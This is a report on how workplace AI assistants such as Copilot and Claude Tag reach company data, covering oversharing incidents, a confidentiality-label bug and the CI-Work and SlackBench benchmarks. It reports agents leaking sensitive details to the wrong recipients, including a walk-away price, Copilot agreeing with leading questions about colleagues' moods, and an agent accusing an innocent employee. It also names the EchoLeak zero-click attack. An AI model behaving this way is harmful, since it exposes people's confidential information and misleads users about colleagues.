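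An administrator must approve the connector before employees can use it with a work account, whichever Claude plan they have (Anthropic lists the free plan among those that can use it). Personal Outlook.com accounts don't need this approval. An administrator who approves the connector for the company's subscription would do well to check whether employees can then connect their work mail to private Claude accounts. Those accounts would have no wider access, but the company would have less control over the conversations in which its mail ended up.

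In all these cases the administrator decides whether to allow the connection, and in most of them the employee decides whether to use it. The people whose messages and files the assistant reads usually have no say.

### Three employees and seven records

With delegated access, each assistant can open only what one person can open. To see the drawback, suppose the thermostat company wants to know whether it could have avoided the delay, and seven records are relevant.

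| Record | Sales manager | Purchasing manager | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chat about switching chips | Yes | No | Yes |
| Laboratory bookings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retailer's contract, with a $150,000 penalty for missing March | Yes | No | No |
| Supplier's warning that the chips will be late | No | Yes | No |
| A dealer's offer of the original chips within a week, for $40,000 extra | No | Yes | No |
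| Safety approval, which covers the original chip from any seller | No | No | Yes |

The sales manager can open four records, the purchasing manager three and the engineer four. Together they can open seven different records (the union of the three sets), because some records are in more than one person's set. The launch plan is the only record all three can open (the intersection).

The purchasing manager, who didn't know about the penalty, turned down the dealer because $40,000 seemed a lot for chips. The sales manager knew about the penalty but not the offer, and only the engineer could see that the dealer's chips would need no new safety test. An assistant with all seven records could work out that paying the dealer would have saved the company $110,000, but no model could work that out from any one employee's records.

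An assistant with delegated access can open only what its user can open, but it can still draw on more than the user has read. Few employees have read everything they are allowed to open, which in Slack includes every public channel in their workspace. For one system to draw on everything the employees can open between them, the company has to give it application access, or people and assistants have to pool what they have read.

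A copied index is a special case because its store may contain all seven records, even though permission trimming limits each answer to one person's set. The model that writes the answer therefore doesn't see all the records together. An overnight analysis of the untrimmed store could connect the penalty with the dealer's offer, but the company would then have to decide who may read the result.

Sharing an assistant's instructions doesn't share the data it can read. When an employee shares a scheduled ChatGPT task that reads Slack, the recipient has to connect their own account and gets no access to the sender's channels or message history. Sharing the assistant's answers, however, does share some of that data. If a purchasing manager posts ChatGPT's summary of a dealer's offer in a public channel, every colleague's assistant can find it from then on.

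### An agent with its own accounts

Anthropic's Claude Tag uses application access. Anthropic launched it on 23 June 2026 as a shared Claude that works in Slack channels (*Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026). Anyone in a channel can give it a task, and the others can see the work and continue it. It was still in public beta in December.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues that delegated access doesn't work here. Three engineers and a product manager may be directing the same task, and none of them is obviously the one whose rights should apply. The agent may also keep working after all four have stopped for the day. An administrator therefore gives Claude its own accounts in Slack, in the code store GitHub and in other systems, and sets what it can use in each channel. As a result, an employee who can't open a code repository can have Claude read it, if the channel's settings allow.

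Anthropic calls giving Claude its own accounts unusual but necessary. It lists predictability among the advantages, since what Claude can do in a channel doesn't depend on who asks. The logs are also clearer than under delegated access, because most of the agent's actions appear under its own accounts rather than an employee's name.

If the thermostat company's administrator gave Claude access to all seven records in a launch channel, any of the three employees could learn that the dealer's offer would have saved $110,000. The engineer could also ask for the retailer's contract. Anthropic notes that administrators can limit a channel to what its least-privileged member may see, but here that would leave little more than the launch plan. The same article reports that the teams that get the most from Claude grant it generous access from the start, but also advises starting with a basic profile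 in a few channels and adding access one grant at a time. Starting with limited access is safer for a company that doesn't yet know what its files contain.

Anthropic plans to add a check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the asking employee's own permissions allowed it. That would stop the engineer from reading the contract. It would also limit each request to what the asking employee can read, so the sales manager would again get an answer without the dealer's offer.

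Claude can also combine the three people's records with their consent, though this is slower. When a task in a channel needs something that only an employee's personal connectors can reach, Claude can ask that employee for permission, and the work then runs under the employee's name. Other people's requests in the thread don't get the same access. The purchasing manager could ask Claude to find the dealer's offer and post the price, the sales manager could do the same with the penalty, and the engineer with the safety approval. Claude could then do the calculation from what they had posted. This depends on all three realising that their records matter, which they failed to do in March.

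Claude Tag also saves what it learns as notes. According to Anthropic, channel notes stay with one channel, while workspace notes, which Claude can save from any public channel, are available to it in every channel of that workspace. If Claude read a supplier's delivery record through a tool connected to one public channel and saved the main point as a workspace note, it could use that point in channels without the tool. Workspace notes also create a smaller version of the copied index's stale-permission problem. When a public channel becomes private, the workspace notes taken from it remain shared until an owner of the company's Claude account deletes them.

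By default, Claude can search all public channels in the workspace, including those it hasn't joined, but no private ones. An owner can limit the search to channels Claude is in, or block it from channels by name, such as any with "-confidential-" in the title. Claude doesn't search the workspace at all from a channel that includes a guest from outside the company, because the reply might include something Slack would have hidden from the guest.

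Accounts that reach many systems are also valuable to intruders. To reduce the risk, Anthropic stores the credentials for Claude Tag's connected tools outside the environment where the model works, and adds them to a request only as it leaves. Anthropic also blocks traffic to any server that the company's settings don't allow, and records every network call Claude makes with the agent's credentials. An administrator who suspects misuse can check those records against the logs of each connected system. The administrator can also revoke the agent's identity, which ends its access everywhere it used that identity and is much less work than going through dozens of employees' accounts.

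## Copilot in use: overshared files and safeguards that failed

Much of the trouble companies have had with Microsoft 365 Copilot comes from files that were open to the wrong people long before anyone switched it on. An assistant with delegated access uses all of an employee's permissions, which have built up over years in thousands of folders. Cleaning up those permissions is harder than revoking an agent's identity, which an administrator can do in one step.

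In June 2024, the Norwegian news site Khrono reported that job applicants' CVs and hiring committees' assessments had been open to every employee of the University of Oslo. The university told Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, that harm was less likely because staff would have had to look for the files or come across them by chance. In *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), or "Copilot with privacy glasses on", Datatilsynet accepted that this argument usually has some merit, but not in an organisation that uses Copilot, which easily brings up material from obscure places that users may not have known they could open. In its experience, it is very common for files to be stored where the wrong people can open them.

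### How an old mistake comes to light

Suppose a salary table sits in a folder that all 4,000 employees of the thermostat company can open, and each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across it in a given year. The chance that at least one employee sees it that year is 1 − 0.9999^4000, or about 33 per cent, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed for a year or two. If an assistant makes each employee ten times as likely to see the table, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999^4000, or about 98 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats employees as independent, but it shows how an assistant can turn a mistake that would probably go unnoticed in a given year into one that someone will almost certainly discover, even though any one employee is still very unlikely to see the file.

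An employee can also now come across confidential information without looking for it. Before, somebody had to open folders they had no business reason to open, or search for a word like "salary". Now a team leader who asks the assistant what to budget for a new engineer may get an answer based on what the current engineers earn.

Customers ran into oversharing during Copilot's first year. Business Insider's *Microsoft's Copilot has an oversharing problem* (2024) reported in November that employees had gained access to personnel documents and a chief executive's email, and that some companies had delayed their roll-outs. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024) repeats a quote from a Microsoft employee familiar with the complaints: "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails." Finnegan, in Computerworld, adds payroll data, confidential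 legal files and strategy documents to the list.

The same Microsoft employee said that Joe Blow could "see everything", which can't be strictly true, because Copilot still shows users only what they have permission to see. If the chief executive's email appeared, Joe Blow must already have had access to the mailbox or to a copy of the messages, perhaps through a setting that an administrator had applied to everyone. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, had noted in August that large companies were holding Copilot back because of poor controls on their data. He called this a much more banal worry than the usual ones about leaks to the model or attacks with hidden instructions.

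The most widely circulated example in December 2026 was a fictional TikTok sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job ending in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), an article in Fortune, quotes Michael Bargury, a security researcher and co-founder of Zenity, who says such things do happen. He says his firm has seen "many cases" in which agents gave employees material information they should not have had.

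Zenity sells software for monitoring agents and raised $125 million in August, so it gains when companies worry about this. Neither Bargury nor the 2024 reports give a number of cases or name a customer, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens. However, a company would have little reason to announce that its staff had read the redundancy list. The mechanism is plausible enough that a few cases would be unsurprising, but it is unclear whether there are dozens or tens of thousands.

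### What the surveys count

Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers responsible for Microsoft 365 at American and British organisations with 500 or more employees. According to *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026), 76 per cent said they had deployed or piloted a tool such as Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43 per cent had completed a thorough review of permissions first. The article's headline is slightly overstated, since some of the others had done a partial review.

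The survey, published in September 2026, also found that 41 per cent had SharePoint sites open to all staff, 33 per cent had files shared with "Everyone", and 35 per cent had former employees' files that current users could still open. These figures are harder to interpret. Every company should have some sites open to all staff, such as those for the holiday calendar and travel rules. An open site is a problem only if it contains material that some staff shouldn't see, and the percentages don't show how often that happens.

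The answers about what respondents know are more worrying because they are hard to reconcile. While 83 per cent said they knew exactly who could open sensitive data at any moment, only 4 per cent could produce a complete access report for an outside auditor within an hour, and 55 per cent would need a day or longer. 91 per cent were confident that they could see which agents were active and what they could reach, but only 22 per cent had a formal policy on what agents may access. In 9 per cent of organisations, an agent takes on the full permissions of whoever deployed it. If a finance director sets up such an agent and shares it, colleagues may be able to use the director's access.

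In Syskit's survey, 90 per cent of organisations had experienced or suspected a security incident in the past two years because of wrong settings or excessive access, but only 39 per cent had confirmed one. The question covered Microsoft 365 as a whole, so we can't tell from either figure how many incidents involved AI.

Concentric AI, which sells data security software, took its figures from its customers' systems instead of asking people. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) gives conflicting accounts of the main result. According to the headline, Copilot could reach the records, but according to the text, it "accessed" almost three million of them per organisation in the first half of 2025. The article also gives an average of just over 3,000 Copilot interactions per organisation. If both figures cover the same activity,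 each interaction would have opened nearly a thousand confidential records on average, so the headline is probably closer to the truth.

Concentric also counted about two million critical business records per organisation that were shared with no restrictions, and more than 400,000 shared with personal accounts. Its customers may not be typical, since a company with well-managed files has less reason to hire it.

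More importantly, an exposed file is disclosed only if somebody who shouldn't know its contents asks a question that matches it, the search finds it, and the model uses it in the answer. Most of the two million records are probably never disclosed, because they are dull or nobody asks about them. Neither firm's published figures include a count of disclosed records.

### A university that asked whether it was ready

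The most useful independent evidence comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which has about 9,000 employees and 43,000 students. In a project with Datatilsynet in spring 2024, it tested Copilot on starting research for a report, taking meeting minutes, and handling cases by email.

Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365*, write that people repeatedly told them Copilot brought no new risk, because it can open only what its user can open. They disagreed, giving the example of an employee judging a colleague's mood from their correspondence. In principle, the employee could read every email and chat message the two had exchanged, but this might take many hours, so hardly anyone would do it. Copilot does it in seconds, and the NTNU team assumed that if something is possible, somebody will do it.

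This objection goes further than the one about salary tables, because no file contains the colleague's mood and so there is no permission to correct. The person who asked was entitled to read the messages, and the sensitive information existed only once Copilot combined them. The team worried especially about managers, who could use Copilot to judge how their staff perform and behave without the staff having any way to find out.

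The judgement may also be wrong. The team found that Copilot tended to agree with whatever a question implied, for instance that "Heine" (Heine Skipenes, who led the report) looked a bit grumpy that day. They thought Copilot would probably invent people's feelings when it had little information. A manager who already suspects somebody of disloyalty could therefore get a confident summary that seems to confirm the suspicion.

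In another of their examples, someone applies for two jobs at NTNU. Public administration rules treat the applications as separate cases, and the assessment made in one must not affect the other. A personnel officer who handles both has a legitimate reason to open both files, and Copilot can open them too when it helps that officer. A careful officer knows to keep the cases apart, but Copilot may mix them. Copilot also didn't distinguish between drafts and final documents, so a rejected comment from an early draft could end up in the wrong case.

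NTNU used a small group of testers for a short time and didn't count disclosures. It did not present the work as scientific, and the version of Copilot it tested is now more than two years old. NTNU also found Copilot's speed very useful, because it could condense large files in minutes, a task that might take a person several days.

NTNU concluded that it wasn't ready to give Copilot to everyone, partly because its information was not in good enough order. It chose to start with selected roles, and Datatilsynet recommended the same to others. Datatilsynet also complained that customers could not switch off Copilot's access to a user's mailbox, where it is practically impossible to track what people have sent.

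NTNU's later guidance for staff, *Copilot*, says not to use the assistant for student or employee cases, confidential documents or strategic plans. That is sensible, but it depends on people following it, and the 2024 report had called it utopian to rely on this in an organisation with more than 70,000 users. The guidance also doesn't control what the search retrieves when somebody asks about something else.

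Larger official trials offer less evidence about oversharing because they concentrated on usefulness. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial with 20,000 British government employees in late 2024, which measured how many people took up Copilot and how they used it. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences in the same period. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, about 300 participants agreed to let the department analyse their data, which it used to study efficiency, quality and satisfaction. None of these measures would detect whether Copilot had revealed a personnel file to someone who should not see it.

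Kimmijser of Microsoft reports in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that a Dutch privacy reassessment in May 2026 again found that Copilot can be used responsibly. The Ministry of Justice's supplier managers carried it out with SURF, an education and research cooperative. The finding is compatible with NTNU's caution, since responsible use can involve a good deal of cleanup.

### Does Copilot only reflect existing rights?

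Microsoft defends Copilot by saying that it returns only material its user already has permission to view. This correctly describes delegated access. The original mistake was saving the salary table in an open folder, which Copilot didn't do. Obscurity was never very good protection either, because company search engines existed before AI assistants, and an employee who searched for "salaries 2024" might have found the table anyway.

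But the people who set those permissions could rely on the effort of searching to limit who found a file. Bargury makes the general point in the Fortune article that companies built their systems on the assumption that enough friction would deter curious people, and agents don't get tired or frustrated. Even if every permission stays the same, many more people may actually see a given file.

Microsoft's guidance for customers, *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. It says that Copilot does not expand anyone's access but makes existing access "far more visible and efficient". It adds that an intruder who takes over an employee's account also gains an AI assistant that can search everything the account can reach.

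The defence therefore shows who made the mistake, but leaves open who should be responsible for fixing it. A company that buys an assistant with this effect has to budget for cleaning up its permissions. A vendor that knows its customers' permissions are often wrong has some duty to warn them before they switch the assistant on, and to make the clean-up manageable.

### When the permission is right and the safeguard fails

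A company can block Copilot from using certain emails and documents, even if the user is allowed to open them. The company labels them with a sensitivity label such as "Confidential", then writes a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026, this protection stopped working for some email.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In a service notice of 3 February, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot Chat pick up messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), from Office 365 for IT Pros. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. TechInformed notes that public copies of the notices don't show when the defect first appeared, how many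 customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected messages (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). Both statements seem right. The mail belonged to the person asking, so this was a much smaller problem than a stranger reading the chief executive's inbox.

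The failure still matters, because someone with access to a draft may not want its contents in another document. Suppose the thermostat company's head of product writes a confidential email about closing a team and leaves it in Drafts. She then asks Copilot for a summary of the quarter's plans to send to everyone. If the summary mentions the closure and she doesn't read it carefully, she may announce the closure herself, which the company wrote its rule to prevent.

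Every permission was correct, so a permission review would not have found the fault. The company would have had to test the rule. Office 365 for IT Pros did this after the fix arrived, by sending a message about an invented "Project Bunny" with a confidential label and asking Copilot about it. Copilot answered that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Office 365 for IT Pros reasonably asks why Microsoft hadn't caught such an obvious case, given that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items.

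Even the correct answer reveals that a confidential message about Project Bunny exists. That is harmless when the user wrote the message, but it might matter more if a company applied the same rule to shared files and an employee asked about a rumoured takeover by name.

Safeguards can also fail under attack. In 2025, researchers showed this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that John describes as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

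### Cleaning up

The obvious remedy for oversharing is to find the files that too many people can open and restrict access to them. Microsoft's tools scan a customer's files for content that is open to the whole company, has no label, or is labeled confidential but open to large groups. Microsoft advises companies to look most closely at the sites that hold the most sensitive material and that Copilot users will search most. The people who run those sites then have to remove unneeded access.

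Correcting permissions file by file is impractical. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than 5,500 hours, or about 139 forty-hour weeks, just to check Concentric's two million unrestricted records. Companies therefore have to correct permissions for whole sites, folders and groups, and accept that they will sometimes cut off someone who needs access. They also have to repeat the work, because new files, group members and sharing links bring the problem back. A company in Syskit's 43 per cent that reviewed everything before launch may have many overshared files again a year later.

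In the meantime, administrators can use the settings described earlier to hide a site from Copilot or limit company-wide search to checked sites.

Labels can protect individual files, but only if they are enforced. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file marked "Highly Confidential" may still be available to Copilot unless the label restricts what users can do with the file or a data loss prevention rule covers Copilot. He suggests that administrators check both before promising the legal department that Copilot can't read its library.

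Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates also take the highest label among their sources. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) found that a report Copilot wrote from highly confidential material had the same label, although he had never set it. This rule may be too cautious, because a harmless one-page summary could be labeled highly confidential if only one of its 20 sources was. If that happens often, employees will learn to remove or ignore labels.

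The larger gap is files with no label, which in most companies must include many old ones. Microsoft plans a control that would keep unlabelled sensitive files and emails out of the answers of Cowork, one of its Copilot agents. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date. The control works only if Microsoft's software has already classified the file or email as sensitive. Software can recognise a bank account number quite reliably, but it will have more trouble recognising that a polite email explaining why a colleague is about to lose her job is sensitive.

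Deleting old files is a less popular remedy that deserves more attention. Concentric found that organisations had, on average, nearly seven million records more than ten years old and ten million duplicates. Duplicates are a particular problem because restricting access to the original leaves the copy open. Deletion permanently removes the exposure and keeps outdated plans out of Copilot's answers. However, companies must keep some records by law, and an old file is occasionally the only record of why a decision was made.

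None of this deals with NTNU's question about a colleague's mood. For that, Skipenes and colleagues suggested keeping Copilot out of places where people write informally, such as Teams chat and email. They also raised the possibility of denying it to managers responsible for staff, which they expected to be controversial. Both measures would work to some extent, but with serious drawbacks. Excluding informal messages, for example, would remove much of what an assistant needs to explain a late product launch.

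### Allowed to read it, but not to pass it on

Suppose the thermostat company has corrected every permission. The head of product can open both the retailer's contract, with its $150,000 penalty for missing the March deadline, and the dealer's offer of chips for an extra $40,000. She asks her assistant to write to the dealer and negotiate a lower price. To explain the hurry, the assistant mentions the penalty, and the dealer now knows that the company could pay far more than $40,000 and still save money. The assistant was allowed to read both documents, but it should not have told the dealer about the penalty.

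The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the idea of contextual integrity in 2004 to describe mistakes of this kind. On her account, whether information flows properly depends on who it is about, who sends and receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Nobody would have minded if the assistant had told the company's finance director about the penalty, but giving the same information to a different recipient can be a breach.

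*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well AI agents handle this. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, made up 125 office tasks in which an employee asks an agent to collect information and send it to somebody. The tasks were split equally among messages to superiors, to more junior staff, to peers, across different parts of an organisation, and to outsiders.

In each task, the agent could find four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not get. GPT-5.2 generated this information, simulated the email, chat and calendar tools the agent used, and judged which pieces appeared in the final message. The team then calculated three rates. Conveyance is the share of needed pieces that the agent passed on, leakage is the share of sensitive pieces it passed on, and the violation rate is the share of tasks in which it passed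 on at least one sensitive piece. A message with three needed pieces and one sensitive piece would score 75 per cent for conveyance and 25 per cent for leakage, and the task would count as a violation.

| Model | Violations (%) | Leakage (%) | Conveyance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8 | 6.1 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 8.8 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3 | 8.4 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9 | 12.1 | 94.6 |
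| GPT-5 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 93.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1 | 14.6 | 96.2 |
| o3 | 32.2 | 13.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 42.6 | 22.0 | 87.7 |
| Grok-3 | 50.9 | 26.7 | 95.0 |

Violation rates ranged from 15.8 to 50.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is less impressive because it left out almost half of what the recipient needed, and an agent that shares less information has fewer chances to leak it.

Fu and colleagues found that agents that conveyed more also tended to leak more. Conveyance correlated moderately with leakage (0.40) and with violations (0.39). A correlation of 0.40 means that differences in conveyance account for only about a sixth of the variation in leakage. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 conveyed almost the same amount, yet GPT-4.1 had about half as many violations, so a model can be that useful without committing as many violations as Grok-3. But every model that conveyed more than 90 per cent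 had violations in at least a quarter of tasks.

GPT-5 leaked 11.2 per cent of the sensitive pieces. If each piece had leaked independently, about 38 per cent of tasks would have contained at least one leak (1 − 0.888^4). The actual figure was 27.8 per cent, so the leaks were clustered. This suggests that GPT-5 often misjudged a whole situation rather than individual details. The models leaked more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to colleagues. But their caution with outsiders was crude, and in one example an agent revealed a company's walk-away price in a negotiation.

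Users unintentionally made GPT-5 leak more when they stressed the task's importance and asked it to be thorough. When they also listed sources to look at, the violation rate nearly doubled, and GPT-5 conveyed slightly less of the necessary information. People often write to assistants this way, so the basic test may understate the problem in ordinary offices.

Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more but also leaked more, possibly because small models miss sensitive details buried in a long transcript. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason helped only slightly. Telling it to withhold sensitive information cut violations from 27.8 to 21.3 per cent, but also cut conveyance from 93 to 81 per cent. A more specific instruction, to consider who was writing to whom and whether each piece of information was appropriate to share, reduced violations almost as much and kept conveyance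 at 85 per cent.

All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and none comes from Anthropic or Google. The paper also lists one of them as Grok-3 in its results and Grok-4 in its appendix. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about assistants on sale in December 2026, which may leak less. But larger models leaked more, which is a reason to test newer assistants before assuming they have improved.

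The judging also adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.2 agreed with human judges on 83 to 91 per cent of decisions about whether a message disclosed something. People agreed with the labels "essential" and "sensitive" in 82.5 to 95 per cent of cases. An agent can't get a perfect score when people disagree about what a colleague may be told.

### Checking everyone in the conversation

Instructions to a model make a leak less likely but don't rule it out. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should not settle for this. They say that filtering a model's inputs and outputs is useful but can't give guarantees, and that software must check every recipient's access rights before the model receives any content.

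When Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, then, the software checks Bob's permissions as well as hers. If Bob can't open the salary table, the model never receives it, so it can't leak the table by mistake or because of how Bob worded his email. Copilot's permission trimming would check only Alice's permissions.

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own documents. A fine-tuned model may reproduce or paraphrase those documents, and no one can remove a document from the model just for users who lack access to it. They therefore allow someone to use the model only if that person is permitted to open every document in its training data.

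The team chooses people and documents so that everyone in the group can open every document, and looks for the group with the most permitted pairs of person and document. In the earlier example with seven records, the sales manager and the engineer can both open the launch plan, the chat about chips and the laboratory bookings. A model trained on those three records could serve both of them, which gives six pairs. Adding the purchasing manager would leave only the launch plan, which gives three. Finding the best group in a large company can take far too long, so the team uses a shortcut that starts from the company's existing access lists. Microsoft offers a version of this in a product called Copilot Tuning.

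The rule would have prevented many of the leaks that worry companies, but it is so strict that it would also prevent a lot of ordinary work. A dealer outside the thermostat company has no right to open its internal files, so an assistant that followed the rule couldn't include even the part number and quantity in an order unless the head of product or a written policy released those details. Within an organization, the rule can be too permissive. Two members of a hiring committee may both be allowed to open an applicant's file for another job, and the software would then let the assistant quote it to them. Compliance with NTNU's rule that one application must not affect the other would still depend on the judgement of the model or the people using it.

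## SlackBench: how well and how fast agents piece together a workplace

The NTNU team worried that an employee could use Copilot to judge a colleague from months of messages, but didn't measure how accurate such judgements would be. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) comes close to measuring this. It gave AI agents a whole Slack workspace to read and asked them, among other things, who on a team was letting others do the work. The agents could open every channel, and the researchers made sure that the record contained enough to settle each question or to show that it had no answer. The scores therefore mostly measure how well an agent finds and understands material it can already open.

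### A workplace built for the test

Companies rarely publish their internal chat, so Li and colleagues made their own by running research projects in a live Slack workspace. People led the projects, and AI coding agents with their own Slack accounts worked as research assistants. One project studied how the wording of a prompt affects a model's use of tools, and another built software to collect conference papers. The messages therefore refer to real code and experiments. The researchers then exported the history, rewrote messages that sounded too much like AI, and corrected claims that didn't match the code. People wrote about 35 per cent of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35 per cent.

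The finished workspace has 15 channels with about 3,000 messages, linked to 14 GitHub repositories and nine Google Docs. At 20 seconds a message, a person could read all the messages in about 17 hours.

The test has 140 tasks of four kinds. In 58 search tasks, the agent has to find a specific fact, such as what one person still has to do on a project. Another 48 tasks test whether the agent hallucinates, or makes up answers. In these, the record doesn't contain the answer, the question assumes something false, or the answer lies outside the period the question allows. The agent has to point this out and give the right reason. In 20 "circumstance inference" tasks, the agent has to work out who fits a description of behaviour. The remaining 14 tasks are summaries, which the researchers score against a checklist.

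Agents had 20 minutes per question and could use read-only tools for Slack and GitHub, a terminal and web search. Li and colleagues tested 33 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps, and averaged three runs of each. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and the researchers agreed with 95.8 per cent of the 264 grading decisions they checked.

### Finding the member who lets others do the work

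To build a circumstance task, the researchers first choose the answer, for example that Bob is the free-rider. They copy the workspace and reassign messages in which Bob reported results, so that other people now report them. They also add vague, non-committal messages from Bob and remove him from some of the threads where people discuss the work. The agent then has to identify the free-rider from this altered history.

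No single message is enough to identify Bob. Anyone may write "still looking into it" once, and a quiet week may only mean someone was busy on another project. The agent has to read several channels, match account numbers to names, and note who takes on tasks and who later reports results. It also has to compare Bob with his colleagues, because everyone's messages sometimes look vague.

In a similar task, one agent accused the wrong person. The question was who kept dismissing one colleague's results in a way that seemed targeted. The answer was Ryan, who repeatedly questioned Marcus's results but not those of a third colleague, Brandon. The agent worked for 129 steps and looked through nearly every substantive channel, but it ruled out the one that contained the pattern because people there seemed to get on well. Near the end it had found nothing clear, but reasoned that since someone had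 raised a concern, "it must exist somewhere". It then accused Chris, who had found a series of bugs in Alex's code, although it had earlier noted that their exchanges looked like normal review.

Every circumstance task in SlackBench had a culprit, so it was correct to assume there was one, but a manager's suspicion may be wrong. Suppose ten of a company's 100 teams have a free-rider, and an agent finds eight of the ten. If it also names somebody in a fifth of the other 90 teams, it accuses 18 innocent people, more than twice as many as it correctly identifies. The one-in-five rate is my assumption, since SlackBench doesn't measure it, and a company would need to know the real rate before using such answers against anyone.

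### Agents against three researchers

The table gives the percentage scores of some of the systems, with the harness in brackets.

| System | Search | Hallucination | Summaries | Circumstances | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Antigravity) | 70.7 | 90.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 80.25 |
| Muse Wonder (Muse Code) | 81.0 | 62.5 | 71.4 | 80.0 | 73.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 67.8 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 73.67 |
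| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | 71.8 | 75.0 | 70.4 | 73.3 | 72.65 |
| GPT 6 Astra (Codex CLI) | 62.1 | 54.2 | 65.7 | 60.0 | 60.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 52.9 | 60.4 | 52.7 | 60.0 | 56.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 52.9 | 20.8 | 51.4 | 41.7 | 41.69 |
| Three human researchers | 91 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 84.5 |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 80.25 per cent, and only five of the 33 combinations scored above 66 per cent. The three researchers, who had not helped to build the test, averaged 84.5 per cent. They could use AI tools such as Claude Code, so the comparison is between agents working alone and people working with agents. The researchers were also new to the workspace, whereas a member of these teams would have known many of the answers without looking them up.

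Li and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 77.0 to 92.0 for the human average. The best agent, Gemini 4 Argon, scored within that interval, so the test doesn't establish that the researchers did better. The other agents scored below it, but their scores are uncertain too. A rough calculation from the number of tasks puts the margin of error for Gemini 4 Argon's score at about 8 points either way. Three people are also too few to show how well researchers in general would do.

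The overall score is a plain average of the four categories, so one summary counts as much as four searches. If every task counted equally, Gemini 4 Argon would score about 80 and the researchers between 87 and 88, a wider gap.

Circumstance inference is the only category in which several agents beat the researchers. The researchers scored 75 per cent, two agents scored 83.3, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85 when it could read the exported files directly. But the category has only 20 tasks, so a 10-point lead amounts to two tasks, and a score of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The result supports the claim that the best agents are roughly as good at this as a stranger with AI tools, but not that they are better.

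### Three versions of one model

The Claude Opus results are better evidence of progress, because the tasks, the harness and the reasoning setting stayed the same. Opus 4.6 scored 41.69. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, scored 56.49, and Opus 5.5, released that September, scored 72.65.

Opus 4.7 scored the same as Opus 4.6 on search and barely higher on summaries, but it was much better at recognising questions that had no good answer. The score on the hallucination tasks rose from 20.8 to 60.4, which accounted for two-thirds of the overall gain. Nearly all the rest came from circumstance inference. Opus 5.5 then gained about 19 points in search and 18 in summaries.

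Part of such a gain can also come from letting a model work longer. At the high reasoning setting, Opus 4.7 scored 67.62, 11 points above its medium score and only 5 below Opus 5.5 at medium. The medium setting may also involve a different amount of work in each version.

### Minutes, steps and dollars

Opus 5.5 took 11.9 steps on average, and Gemini 4 Argon took more than 20. Li and colleagues don't report how many minutes the agents took, so the firmest figure for speed is the limit of 20 minutes per question.

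Running Muse Wonder, Meta's model, on all 140 tasks cost about $143 in Meta's own harness, or $1.02 per task and about $1.40 per correct answer. The same model in Claude Code cost more than $500, or over $3.57 per task, and scored 3 points lower. The cheapest system completed the whole test for less than a dollar.

If an employee costs $60 an hour, $1.02 pays for about one minute of work. Muse Wonder got about a quarter of the test wrong, so its answers need checking. Having a person check an answer will usually cost more than the answer did, so a company may be tempted to skip the check. At this price, the thermostat company could spend about $4,000 to ask whether each of its 4,000 employees was doing their share of the work, although the agent would have far more to read there than in 15 channels.

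### Reading the files instead of searching them

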